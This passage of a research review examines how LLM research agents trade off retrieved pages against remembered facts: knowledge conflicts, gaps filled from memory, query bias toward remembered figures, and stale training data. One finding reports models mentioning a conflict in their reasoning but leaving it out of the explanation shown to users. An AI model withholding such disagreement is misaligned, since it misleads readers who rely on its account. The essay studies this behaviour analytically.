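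The models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed the instruction to answer from their own knowledge much better, probably in part because their task was easier. The contradiction was one sentence with a random wrong answer, and the prompt warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from existing collections of real competing answers, so those passages are closer to what a research agent finds on the web.

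The prompt's wording also affects how often a model follows the page. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a strict prompt that told it to rely only on the page and a loose one that invited it to use "reasonable judgment based on what you know". GPT-4 followed the page less often under the loose prompt, and its choice depended more on how confident it was in its own answer.

A typical request for a report probably most resembles the last two tasks in the list above, because it asks for a full account based on many sources and rarely forbids the model to add background knowledge. The prompt for the two-passage task included an instruction to reflect "the comprehensive view of all given contexts", even where they contradict each other, and a report-writing prompt could include nearly the same instruction. The prompt for combining both sources also included a note that the passage might be unreliable.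 This comparison is an inference, because Sun and colleagues didn't test research agents or their prompts.

In both tasks, the right response was to give the two competing answers, and the models were bad at this. On the two-passage task, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible. The score gives partial credit, and if it is calculated in the usual way, always naming just one of the two correct answers would earn about 67. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, almost never selected exactly the two correct answers when the contradiction was plausible. These results suggest that a research agent that remembers 12,000 and reads 9,000 will often give one number and leave out the disagreement.

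A stricter prompt would resemble the passage-only task. But when Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q a similar instruction, it brought only a modest gain, so an instruction that works almost perfectly on a single sentence may do much less for a long report.

The same conflict can distort audits, because many use a language model as the judge. Sun and colleagues describe a test in which a passage recommended treating a toothache at home with remedies such as motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the correct answer in the key was yes. A model answered in line with the passage, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). If a judge's memory has the manufacturer's headcount as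 12,000, the judge might likewise fail a report for correctly repeating page 3's 9,000, or pass one that attributes 12,000 to that page.

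## What does the model write when the answer is long and the pages leave gaps?

In a conflict test, the page always contains an answer to the question, but a report on the manufacturer needs much more than any one page supplies. Page 3 may give the headcount, but the report also needs a sentence on what the firm makes, a definition of contract manufacturing, some history of the industry and a transition between paragraphs. The agent has rarely searched for each of these separately. This leaves many small evidence gaps, which the model may fill from something other than the pages.

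A model that gives the page's figure of 9,000 in nearly every conflict test could therefore still write a report that draws heavily on memory. This is an inference, because very few conflict studies measure long text with citations. In most of them, the model only has to give a single name, number or choice. The available evidence on gaps comes mostly from short answers to questions that the documents don't settle, and from long answers without citations.

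### Famous names in uninformative texts

Wang and Song tested conflicts and gaps in the same experiment. They took 995 public figures from the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia and wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. A model then labelled each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. They instructed it to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and gave it a "cannot determine" option for every label.

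The texts came in four versions:

- **Explicit conflict:** the person is, for example, a 58-year-old plumber who lives in Winnipeg.
- **Implicit conflict:** the text gives the same facts through hints, such as a birth year and a job fixing leaking pipes.
- **Agreement:** the facts match the celebrity's real life.
- **Missing evidence:** the text contains none of the facts, only that the person has joined a community choir and practises every evening.

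Wang and Song also ran each text with up to four control names. One shared the celebrity's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single character, and one was an unrelated synthetic name. Because the text stayed the same, if a model gave more of the celebrity's real details under the famous name than under the controls, the extra details came from the model's memory. The three models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and each received 121,594 different prompts. In a separate test, the models recognized 93–99% of the celebrities.

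When the text contradicted what they knew, none of the models chose a remembered label. When the text lacked the facts, Claude and Gemini always chose "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for synthetic names, and the difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when the text read "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". Sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect, and the near-miss names had an effect in about 1% of cases.

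GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 unsupported labels to people with famous names, and 354 of those labels (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. A fact checker would pass nearly all of them, just as they would pass a correct headcount of 12,000 that the model remembered but that isn't on page 3. The conflict test did not reveal this problem, because GPT-5.6 Luna had a perfect record on it, as did the other two models.

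Wang and Song count a label as an error whenever nothing in the text supports it, even if the text really is about the celebrity. By the same standard, a headcount that isn't on page 3 is unsupported even though the page is about the manufacturer the model remembers. We could still defend some of the labels, because many people who read about Sheryl Crow's vegetable garden would assume she was the singer, and the prompt allowed facts that the text clearly implied.

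How long a person had been in the public eye mattered more than how many people looked them up. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people with steady attention on Wikipedia through the year, and 7.3 points for those with a single month of heavy traffic. The difference between the most-viewed and least-viewed thirds of the sample was too small to distinguish from chance. People with steady attention probably appear in more of the training text, although Wang and Song didn't measure that. If this is the reason, we would expect an agent to fill gaps from memory more often when reporting on an old multinational than on a firm that was briefly in the news.

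The effect on labels is unlikely to be due to chance for this model. Wang and Song used 300 of the celebrities to settle their hypotheses, then tested those hypotheses on the other 695, where the difference for occupation was 16.3 points. But the effect appeared in only one of three models, in texts of a sentence or two, and they ran each prompt only once.

### Incentives and safeguards

Wang and Song then added a sentence to the prompt. One version warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, another promised a bonus for every specific label, and a third told the model to work as fast as it could. When the text contained no evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered label more often for a famous name than for a synthetic one, and the table shows the difference in percentage points.

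| Label | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat of removal | Bonus for specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

For occupation, the threat added 8.7 points and the bonus 12.4, calculated from unrounded figures. The bonus rewarded guessing, so its effect is easy to understand. The threat concerned only accuracy, but the remembered labels were accurate as facts about the celebrity. A model that takes accuracy to mean truth about the world rather than agreement with the text might therefore supply more of them. Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points under every version.

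A request for a "comprehensive and accurate" report might work like the threat and the bonus together, since it calls for true statements and discourages blanks. Wang and Song didn't test such requests, but they found that the incentives hardly mattered when the text contradicted memory. In those cases, the rate of remembered labels stayed below 0.1% for all three models.

Two safeguards reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's remembered occupations, ages and countries to zero. One reminded the model that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other replaced the name with a placeholder. The main drawback was in answers about gender. With the reminder, the model's accuracy on texts that indicated the person's gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because it chose "cannot determine" more often. With the placeholder, accuracy rose to 100%, because the pronouns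 were the only clue left. But masking names requires software that reliably finds them, and it doesn't work when a task depends on who the person is.

Both safeguards would be hard to use in a research agent. The reminder tells the model that the person isn't the one it remembers, which would be false for the manufacturer. Hiding the name would prevent the agent from looking up the company. A developer could hide the name after the search, when the model drafts the report from its notes, but Wang and Song didn't test this.

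A famous name can also influence a judgement without adding a false or unsupported fact. Wang and Song asked the models to rate job applicants from 1 to 10 for a senior leadership role, using only a note about their hobbies. A celebrity's name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from a baseline of 1.08, even though Gemini never stated an occupation from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but that result didn't hold up statistically in the 695 cases set aside for confirmation. Reports contain many similar judgements, such as that the manufacturer is well placed to expand. It is much harder for an auditor to check whether such an opinion came from the page than to look for a headcount on page 3.

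### Recalling, inferring and guessing

A model that answers without enough evidence may be recalling a fact, guessing or drawing an inference. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them. They called a text sufficient if it contained enough information to give a plausible answer, even a wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro made this judgement for three sets of questions, after matching human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

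When the text was insufficient, leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. They also declined to answer less often once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). We would expect some drop, because the documents answer many of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident. If so, a page about the manufacturer's history might make an agent more likely to state a headcount that the page doesn't contain.

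Joren and colleagues looked at how models could answer correctly from insufficient text. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text named the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model had to know the role already. Something similar happens in a report when a page supports most of a sentence and the model fills in the rest from memory. Models could also answer correctly by guessing, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

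The researchers believe facts the models had learned in training explain most of the 35–62%. But the models also correctly answered some questions they had got wrong without documents. An incomplete text may have helped the model recall a fact, as the truncated Wikipedia passages did in the study by Calderon and colleagues. The text may also have narrowed the choices enough for a lucky guess.

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ruled out recall by using invented news. GPT-4o created 15 series of fictional events with fictional people and organizations, then wrote articles and multiple-choice questions about them. One question asks what the writer of an investigative piece with a certain hashtag had questioned about a certification program. One article names Selvia Renek as the writer, and another reports what Renek questioned. Without the first article, nothing connects her to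 the piece, so the correct choice is "unanswerable".

The models often answered even when an article they needed was missing. Qwen2.5-32B, the best model overall, answered 79.4% of these two-step questions correctly with all the articles, but recognized only 41.7% of them as unanswerable when one was missing. In a smaller sample, GPT-4 Turbo's figures were 88% and 25.3%. When the missing article was the one that connected the two facts, in 70–91% of their errors the models skipped that step and gave the answer that would have been correct with all the articles.

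Even a match with the model's closed-book answer doesn't prove that a claim came from memory. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo some of the two-step questions with four answer options but without the articles. The questions were about events that never happened, so the model couldn't have read about them before, yet it got 53.6% right, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers suspect that it assigned the correct options a higher probability because another language model had written them. An exact headcount such as 12,000 is much harder to guess than one option out of four, so matching it is stronger evidence of memory than matching a yes-or-no answer or a vague description.

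Newer models show no consistent tendency to fill gaps from memory. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5, on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and on versions of them with fictional names, dates and numbers. Some questions asked for information that neither version contained. If the models were using memory to answer these, they should have declined more often when the names were fictional, because they would have had nothing to recall.

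On the unanswerable questions that would have needed reasoning, two models did decline more often with fictional names, by 4.2 and 2.3 points. A third declined less often, by 5.5 points, and the differences for the other six could have been due to chance. Tighidet and colleagues see only a hint of an effect. These results, and the two models that always chose "cannot determine" in Wang and Song's experiment, suggest that some models tend to fill gaps from memory, but that knowing the subject doesn't automatically lead a model to do so.

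Tighidet and colleagues found that familiarity helped models use facts that were in the text. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, every model scored 6.5–8.1 points lower on the fictional version. But when a model got such a question wrong, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time. Familiarity with a subject may therefore help a model read a page without adding remembered facts to its answer.

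### Longer answers

Multiple-choice tests and questions with a single answer make it easy for a model to decline. A request to write about a subject is different, because the model decides for itself what to include. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, measured how much nine models added to the facts they received:

1. GPT-4o split 200 Wikipedia articles into statements that each contained one fact, and the researchers kept 50 per article.
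2. A model received between 2 and 50 of these statements and the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic.
3. GPT-4o split the model's answer into single-fact statements too.
4. Another program scored how well the supplied facts supported each statement. Tao and colleagues classed a statement as coming from memory if the score was too low.

In one example, GPT-4o received four facts about the engines and seating of the Boeing 717. It repeated them and added that the plane can carry up to 117 passengers.

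Tao and colleagues put the share from memory at about 30%. When the models were given 50 facts, it was 28–34% for eight of them and 51% for Phi-3, a small model. With only 10 facts, it ranged from 27% to 76%. The models date from the first half of 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

An unsupported statement may not have come from memory, and the scoring program could be wrong. But two smaller experiments suggest that a good part of the 30% did come from memory. In the first, Tao and colleagues told the models to use "the provided context only" for 20 of the topics, and the unsupported statements almost disappeared. If the scoring program had been failing to recognize paraphrases, it would have kept marking statements as unsupported.

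The second experiment was about university protests in April 2024, which were probably too recent to be in the models' training text. Given 50 facts about the protests, the models added little of their own. We would expect this if they normally add what they remember, although a single topic is weak evidence.

The models also left out some of the facts they were given. With 25 or more facts, they used those in the first quarter of the list most, and no model used them all. A research agent with long notes might likewise overlook the manufacturer's correct figure of 9,000 near the end and write a remembered 12,000. The model might never have compared the two figures, even though it would look as if it had chosen its memory over the notes. Tao and colleagues didn't test this, because the facts they supplied agreed with the models' memory.

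Their 30% comes from requests to "tell me about" a topic, which left the models free to add background and didn't require citations, so it isn't an estimate for cited reports. In the trace of AI-Q by Hirsch and colleagues, only about 10% of the sentences that needed a citation had no origin in the orchestrator's inputs. The two figures come from different models and methods, so we can't attribute the difference to the citations.

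### Longer inputs

A research agent also reads far more text than most conflict tests contain. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of text changes how much a model relies on memory. For each of two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they chose 300 questions that the model always answered the same way. They paired each question with a passage that either agreed with the model's answer or contradicted it, and surrounded the passage with more and more irrelevant text.

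As the input text grew longer, the models more often gave their remembered answer when the passage contradicted it. They were also better at reporting the passage when it agreed with their memory, and this advantage grew with length, reaching 10 points for Llama. Answers were limited to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the experiment tested long inputs, not long reports.

Making a model better at finding facts in a long text can also make it rely on irrelevant text. Fu and colleagues tried STRING, a method that changes how a model tracks word positions. It helped models find the right passage, but when the whole text was irrelevant, it also led them to take wrong answers from it, even though they could have answered correctly from memory. An agent with the same weakness might fill the gap on page 3 with another company's headcount from that page.

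An older result seems to show the opposite. In a 2022 experiment cited by Jeripity Venkata, models kept their remembered answer less than 3.6% of the time when they received 50–100 passages. The difference may be due to the kind of text, because Fu and colleagues added text unrelated to the question, whereas passages retrieved for a question are usually relevant to it and several may repeat the answer.

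For any one sentence of a report, most of an agent's context resembles that irrelevant text. Only a few of the pages it has read will mention the manufacturer's headcount, while the rest cover the company's products, history and competitors. Onweller and colleagues found that agents supported fewer of their claims as they searched more, which looked like weak evidence against the idea that agents write from memory. But if longer contexts make agents rely more on memory, as they did with the two small models, extra searching could fill some gaps and still increase the number of remembered claims.

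## Do agents favour pages that agree with what they remember?

A research agent chooses most of the pages it reads, so a remembered fact can influence a report before any page contradicts it. Suppose the model remembers that the manufacturer has 12,000 employees, while some web pages have that figure and others have 9,000. The remembered figure could affect the work at four stages:

1. The agent writes a query that includes "12,000 employees", and the search engine returns pages containing those words.
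2. The results include both figures, but the agent opens only a page with 12,000.
3. The agent reads both kinds of page and gives more weight to the one that matches its memory.
4. The agent's notes favour 9,000, but the report has 12,000, or has one figure and no mention of the disagreement.

In most conflict tests the researchers choose the pages, so the tests can't detect bias in how an agent writes its queries or chooses among the results.

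### Two pages that disagree

Xie and colleagues found that models mostly followed passages contradicting their remembered answer when they saw nothing else. They also gave the models supporting and contradicting passages together. The basic supporting passage was background text the model had written itself. The table shows how often four of the eight models kept the remembered answer on simple factual questions, excluding "uncertain" responses.

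| Model | 0 of 2 passages support memory | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 83.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 87.7% |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. Their results with one passage supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it are weak evidence for that. A model with no preference would give the remembered answer half the time, and the share across all eight models was 43–65%.

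In the uneven sets, GPT-4 sided with the majority 91.0% of the time when two of three passages supported its memory, but only 49.7% of the time when two of three opposed it. Six of the eight models sided with the majority more often when it supported their memory, while PaLM2 and Llama2-70B did so less often.

The order of the passages sometimes mattered more. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. Order hardly affected GPT-4, but it kept its remembered answers more often for popular subjects, including about 80% of them for the most popular questions. The models had usually written the supporting passage themselves, so some of the preference may have been for familiar wording, which a web page wouldn't share.

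Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, looked for other features that make a page convincing to a model. They gave a model two paragraphs from web pages on a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one paragraph supporting "yes" and the other "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

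Relevance to the question raised a paragraph's win rate most. The rate rose substantially when the researchers put "The following text is about the question" and the question itself at the top. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered it.

These results don't show whether memory also mattered, because the prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, and Wan and colleagues had discarded paragraphs that didn't lead the model to the expected answer on their own. But the results suggest that memory could have an indirect effect. If an agent remembers 12,000 and puts it in its query, pages with that figure will look more relevant to the query, and the agent may give them more weight.

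### How a user's wrong guess changes a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, followed ten models from the query to the answer. They built small fictional worlds of 19–29 very short documents each, so they knew the right answer and what each document supported. In one world, the question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records named the correct author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later records named Maren Corvane.

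The agent could make eight tool calls, each to run a search or open a document. A search returned up to three titles with nine-word snippets. In one condition, the agent received only the question. In another, the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

The table compares results across 200 worlds when the user offers no guess and when the user offers a wrong one, with arrows running from the first condition to the second. An opposing page supports the correct answer against the user's guess. Among runs in which the agent opened an opposing page, the last column shows how often it gave a wrong answer that mentioned the wrong candidate.

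| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Search returned an opposing page | Agent opened one | Wrong answer after opening one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
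| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The tenth model, Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison. The small gains for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 could be due to chance.

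The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong mainly in their queries. Luna included the name the user suggested in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user made no guess, and its searches mostly returned pages that agreed with the guess. Sol never gave the user's wrong answer after opening a page that disagreed with it.

The search tool probably made this failure worse. It ranked documents by matching keywords, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" favoured documents containing that name. A commercial search engine might return a page that discusses both candidates.

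Qwen3-Next usually received an opposing page but often didn't open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened these pages nearly as often as before, but were then more likely to give the wrong answer. In those three models, much of the increase in wrong answers arose after the agent had the evidence, when it weighed the pages or wrote its answer.

This explains why opening more opposing pages didn't always help. In an exploratory test, Xiao and Yu told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Sol opened opposing pages 39.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 40.0 points, because it had lacked the evidence. GLM-5 had already been opening opposing pages. It opened them only 1.5 points more often, but its accuracy rose by 30.1 points, so the instruction probably changed how it used what it read.

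MiniMax opened opposing pages 7.0 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. It already struggled to choose between contradictory records when the user made no guess. The instruction may also have lowered its accuracy by making it look for reasons to doubt the correct author after it had settled on her, though Xiao and Yu didn't test that explanation.

### A guess is not a memory

The names in this experiment were invented, so the agents couldn't have favoured Maren Corvane because of anything they remembered from training. The user also supplied the guess, and a model may defer to a user without preferring its own beliefs. A remembered headcount differs in both ways, because the model may have good reason to be confident in it and the user hasn't mentioned it.

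In another condition, closer to the case of a research agent, Xiao and Yu left out the user's guess and told the agent to state its own initial hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, depending on the model, and only GLM-5's gain of 9.5 points was statistically significant. Stating its own guess therefore didn't reliably make an agent less accurate.

However, a guess about an invented person has no learned fact behind it, so a model has little reason to stick to it. In Jeripity Venkata's conversation test, which used questions about real subjects, some models did stick to their earlier answers, especially on well-known subjects. A real memory might therefore affect a search more than these guesses did, but neither study combined a real memory with a search.

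An agent can also appear to favour remembered facts when it is following the order of the search results. Xiao and Yu gave agents three tool calls and the same three documents on the first results page, changing only whether the wrong or the right document came first. In nine models, putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66.0 points. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order detectably affected only Qwen3-Next, by 7.5 points.

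Opus 5 had resisted the user's wrong guess, but it sometimes gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first. It did so in 43% of the 142 runs in which it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. If the first result for the manufacturer gives 12,000 and the agent stops there, its report will match the model's memory even if memory had no influence.

Earlier steps can also keep an agent on the wrong path. Xiao and Yu filled an agent's record with ten steps of fruitless searching, then measured how often it switched to a more productive line of searching. Eight of nine models switched less often than after ten neutral steps of similar length. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and 3.6–17.4 points for the other seven. Describing the earlier steps as someone else's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. A research plan built on a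 wrong fact from memory could therefore misdirect a search simply because the first few steps followed it.

### Repeated pages and large collections

Many web pages copy one another. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models treat repetition as independent support. The study collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions. For 200 randomly chosen questions, four models received up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. The documents either came from different sources or were paraphrases of a single one.

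Different documents changed the model's answer in 63–68% of cases, and paraphrases changed it in 70–77%. Paraphrases changed it more often only in larger sets. With one or two documents, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer more often when the documents came from different sources.

The poor quality of the documents may explain part of the result. An automated judge rated three quarters of the collection as weak evidence. One document listed as evidence that diamond mining doesn't help local economies is only a bibliography entry. Ten documents from different sources may therefore contain fewer than ten useful arguments.

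Repetition had less effect on Llama-3.1-70B when it started with one document on each side, but this wasn't consistent across smaller models. Llama-3.1-70B also kept its initial answer slightly more often when the document that agreed with that answer came first.

Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document to check. The model named the right document for only 26% of questions. An agent's account of why it trusted a page is therefore poor evidence of what influenced its answer.

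When a real report gives a widely repeated figure, it is hard to tell whether the agent used it because many pages gave it or because the model remembered it. If dozens of company directories copied 12,000 from an old press release, an agent will find many pages with that figure. The same copies may also have been in the model's training text, which would lead it to remember 12,000 as the answer.

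Giving a model more pages can also reduce its reliance on memory. The low figure that Jeripity Venkata cites for models with 50–100 passages comes from *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022). They repeated Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping experiment with more passages and swapped the answer in every one. On Natural Questions, their main model had a memorization ratio of 14.1% when trained and tested with one passage, and 3.6% with 100. On TriviaQA, another question set, the ratio fell from 34.8% to 8.5%.

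Much of this reduction came from training rather than from the number of passages the model received when answering. The model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% on Natural Questions when tested with a single passage. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model comes to rely on retrieved text when its training passages usually contain the answer.

Chen and colleagues replaced the answer with a substitute in a random half of the passages that contained it. On Natural Questions, the model then gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers interpret this as the model using its memory to choose between answers when the passages are evenly split.

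Some of that preference may have come from clues that the name swap left in the passages, and the preference weakened when the researchers used more realistic alternatives. Most of the memory again came from the extra training on question answering, so the percentages don't apply directly to a modern research agent.

### When agreement is a reason to trust a page

Favouring a page that fits existing knowledge can be rational. A pharmacist who reads a dose ten times the usual one will suspect a misprint before doubting what they know about the drug. A model can likewise have good reason to doubt a page that contradicts what it learned from many documents.

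How far this justifies relying on memory depends on how accurate the memory is. Suppose that memory and the page are independent, they disagree, and exactly one of them is right. If m is the chance that memory is right about this kind of fact, and p is the chance that such a page is right, then

chance that memory is right = m(1 − p) ÷ [m(1 − p) + p(1 − m)]

If the model's headcounts are right 90% of the time and pages like page 3 are right 80% of the time, the remembered 12,000 has a 69% chance of being correct. If the model's headcounts are right only half the time, that chance falls to 20%.

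In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the models' memories were wrong about as often as they were right. Without documents, and before the researchers filtered out uncertain memories, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the factual questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly. GPT-4 answered 50.8% correctly and 48.7% incorrectly. Those rates don't justify a general preference for memory, although the models were probably more accurate on popular subjects, where GPT-4's preference for memory was strongest.

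Agreement between a page and the model's memory is also weaker evidence when both come from the same source. The supporting passage that the model wrote, for example, added no new evidence. If a model learned the figure 12,000 from a company directory and its agent later opens that directory, the match confirms only that the model remembered the page correctly.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models on questions where trusting memory was right. They wrote false documents on psychology, economics and health, using only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. The models still gave the document's false answer in most cases. So when a single believable document contradicts a well-founded memory, the greater danger may be that the model gives its memory too little weight.

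Many questions in a report have no well-founded answer for a model to remember. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on contentious issues, from drone warfare to whether golf is a sport. Before seeing any arguments, a model took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. Human-written arguments still changed the models' positions on many issues. Triedman and Shmatikov don't say whether models should be this easy to sway, because they think it depends on the issue and the user.

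Even a well-founded memory doesn't justify searching only for pages that agree with it. If the model is 90% sure that a company has 12,000 employees, a page listing 9,000 may be the only sign that the company has just laid off a quarter of its staff. An agent that puts 12,000 in every query may never see that page.

It also doesn't justify hiding the disagreement from the reader. In multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's memory. Those that did were much more likely to keep the correct remembered answer. But Gemini and two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so a reader who saw only the explanation would often not learn of it.

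## When does outdated memory override a newer page?

Suppose the manufacturer had 12,000 employees in 2024 and has since laid off a quarter of them, so page 3 gives 9,000. The model's 12,000 comes from text that was correct when it was written. Most conflict tests set a true statement against a false one, and a model can sometimes tell them apart by plausibility alone. Here both figures are plausible, and each was correct at some point. The agent has to work out how old each figure is, but a remembered figure comes without a date, and the page may not give one either.

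A remembered figure becomes less reliable as it ages. The earlier calculation assumed that such memories are right 90% of the time, which gave the remembered 12,000 a 69% chance of being correct when weighed against page 3. Now suppose the memory is two years old and headcounts have an even chance of changing each year. The chance that the memory is still right, before considering the page, falls to 0.9 × 0.5² = 22.5%. Weighing it against the page with the same formula lowers that to 7%.

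### Old text in new training data

Developers often publish a cutoff date for a model's training text, but much of that text is far older than the cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well several open models predicted each version. RedPajama's training text included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet the model predicted the versions from mid-2019 best.

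Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 collections contain article versions dating back to 2016. Software that developers use to remove duplicates often misses copies that differ by only a few characters.

The number of copies of a page in the training data seems to matter more than the date of the newest copy. Models trained on the Pile, a collection with three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, predicted the March 2020 versions of pages best. A model trained after developers removed the duplicates predicted earlier versions best.

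All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and predicting an article well isn't the same as answering questions from it. But an old headcount probably has the same advantage over a new one, because years of articles and directories repeat it while only a few recent pages give the new figure.

### Missing the newer fact or preferring the old one

A model that gives an outdated answer may never have learned the newer one, or it may have learned both and still give the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call the second case parametric temporal conflict. They tested four open-weight models with 1.5–8 billion weights on 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The models answered without retrieved pages.

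For each change, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the old and new names. They counted a case as a conflict if it met three conditions:

1. The old name was more probable after a plain question, such as who is the company's chief executive.
2. The new name was more probable after a question with a date from the new holder's term, such as who was chief executive as of 2023.
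3. After the dated question, the new name had an average probability of at least about 5% per token. This was meant to exclude names the model hadn't learned.

The models preferred the old name in 53–54% of all cases, barely above chance. Among the cases that met the third condition, only 4–10% were conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B had the most conflicts, 596, but these made up only about 13% of the cases in which it preferred the old name. In most of the others, the model either hadn't learned the newer name well enough or still preferred the old one when given a date.

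The researchers then tried two additions to the plain question: a short date at the start and an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact. The table shows how often each addition made the new name more probable.

| Model | Conflict cases | Date added | Instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 79% | 15% |
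| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 81% | 19% |

Hossain and colleagues selected the cases behind the 61–81% because a dated question already favoured the new name. The result therefore mainly shows that a shorter date cue usually works too, not that a date corrects most outdated answers. The researchers also compared only the old and new names. When the models wrote freely, they often produced no name, and no method consistently led them to the new one.

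An agent also can't easily tell which questions need a date. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal states, and it ranked a random conflict above a random non-conflict 47–66% of the time, where 50% is chance.

In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, possibly because the models had seen the new names from earlier changes often enough to prefer them and had hardly learned the new names from later changes. If so, outdated memory would be most likely to override a newer page when the fact changed a few years before the end of the training text, because the model has learned the new fact but has seen the old one more often.

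### Do changing facts resist correction?

If page 3 gives the current headcount, the newer fact is in the context even if the model never learned it. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested in *DYNAMICQA* whether models are less likely to follow a page when the fact in question changes over time. They gave Wikipedia passages to three models with about 7 billion weights each, after replacing the answer in half of the passages. They separated changing facts from static ones by the number of edits in Wikidata, a public database.

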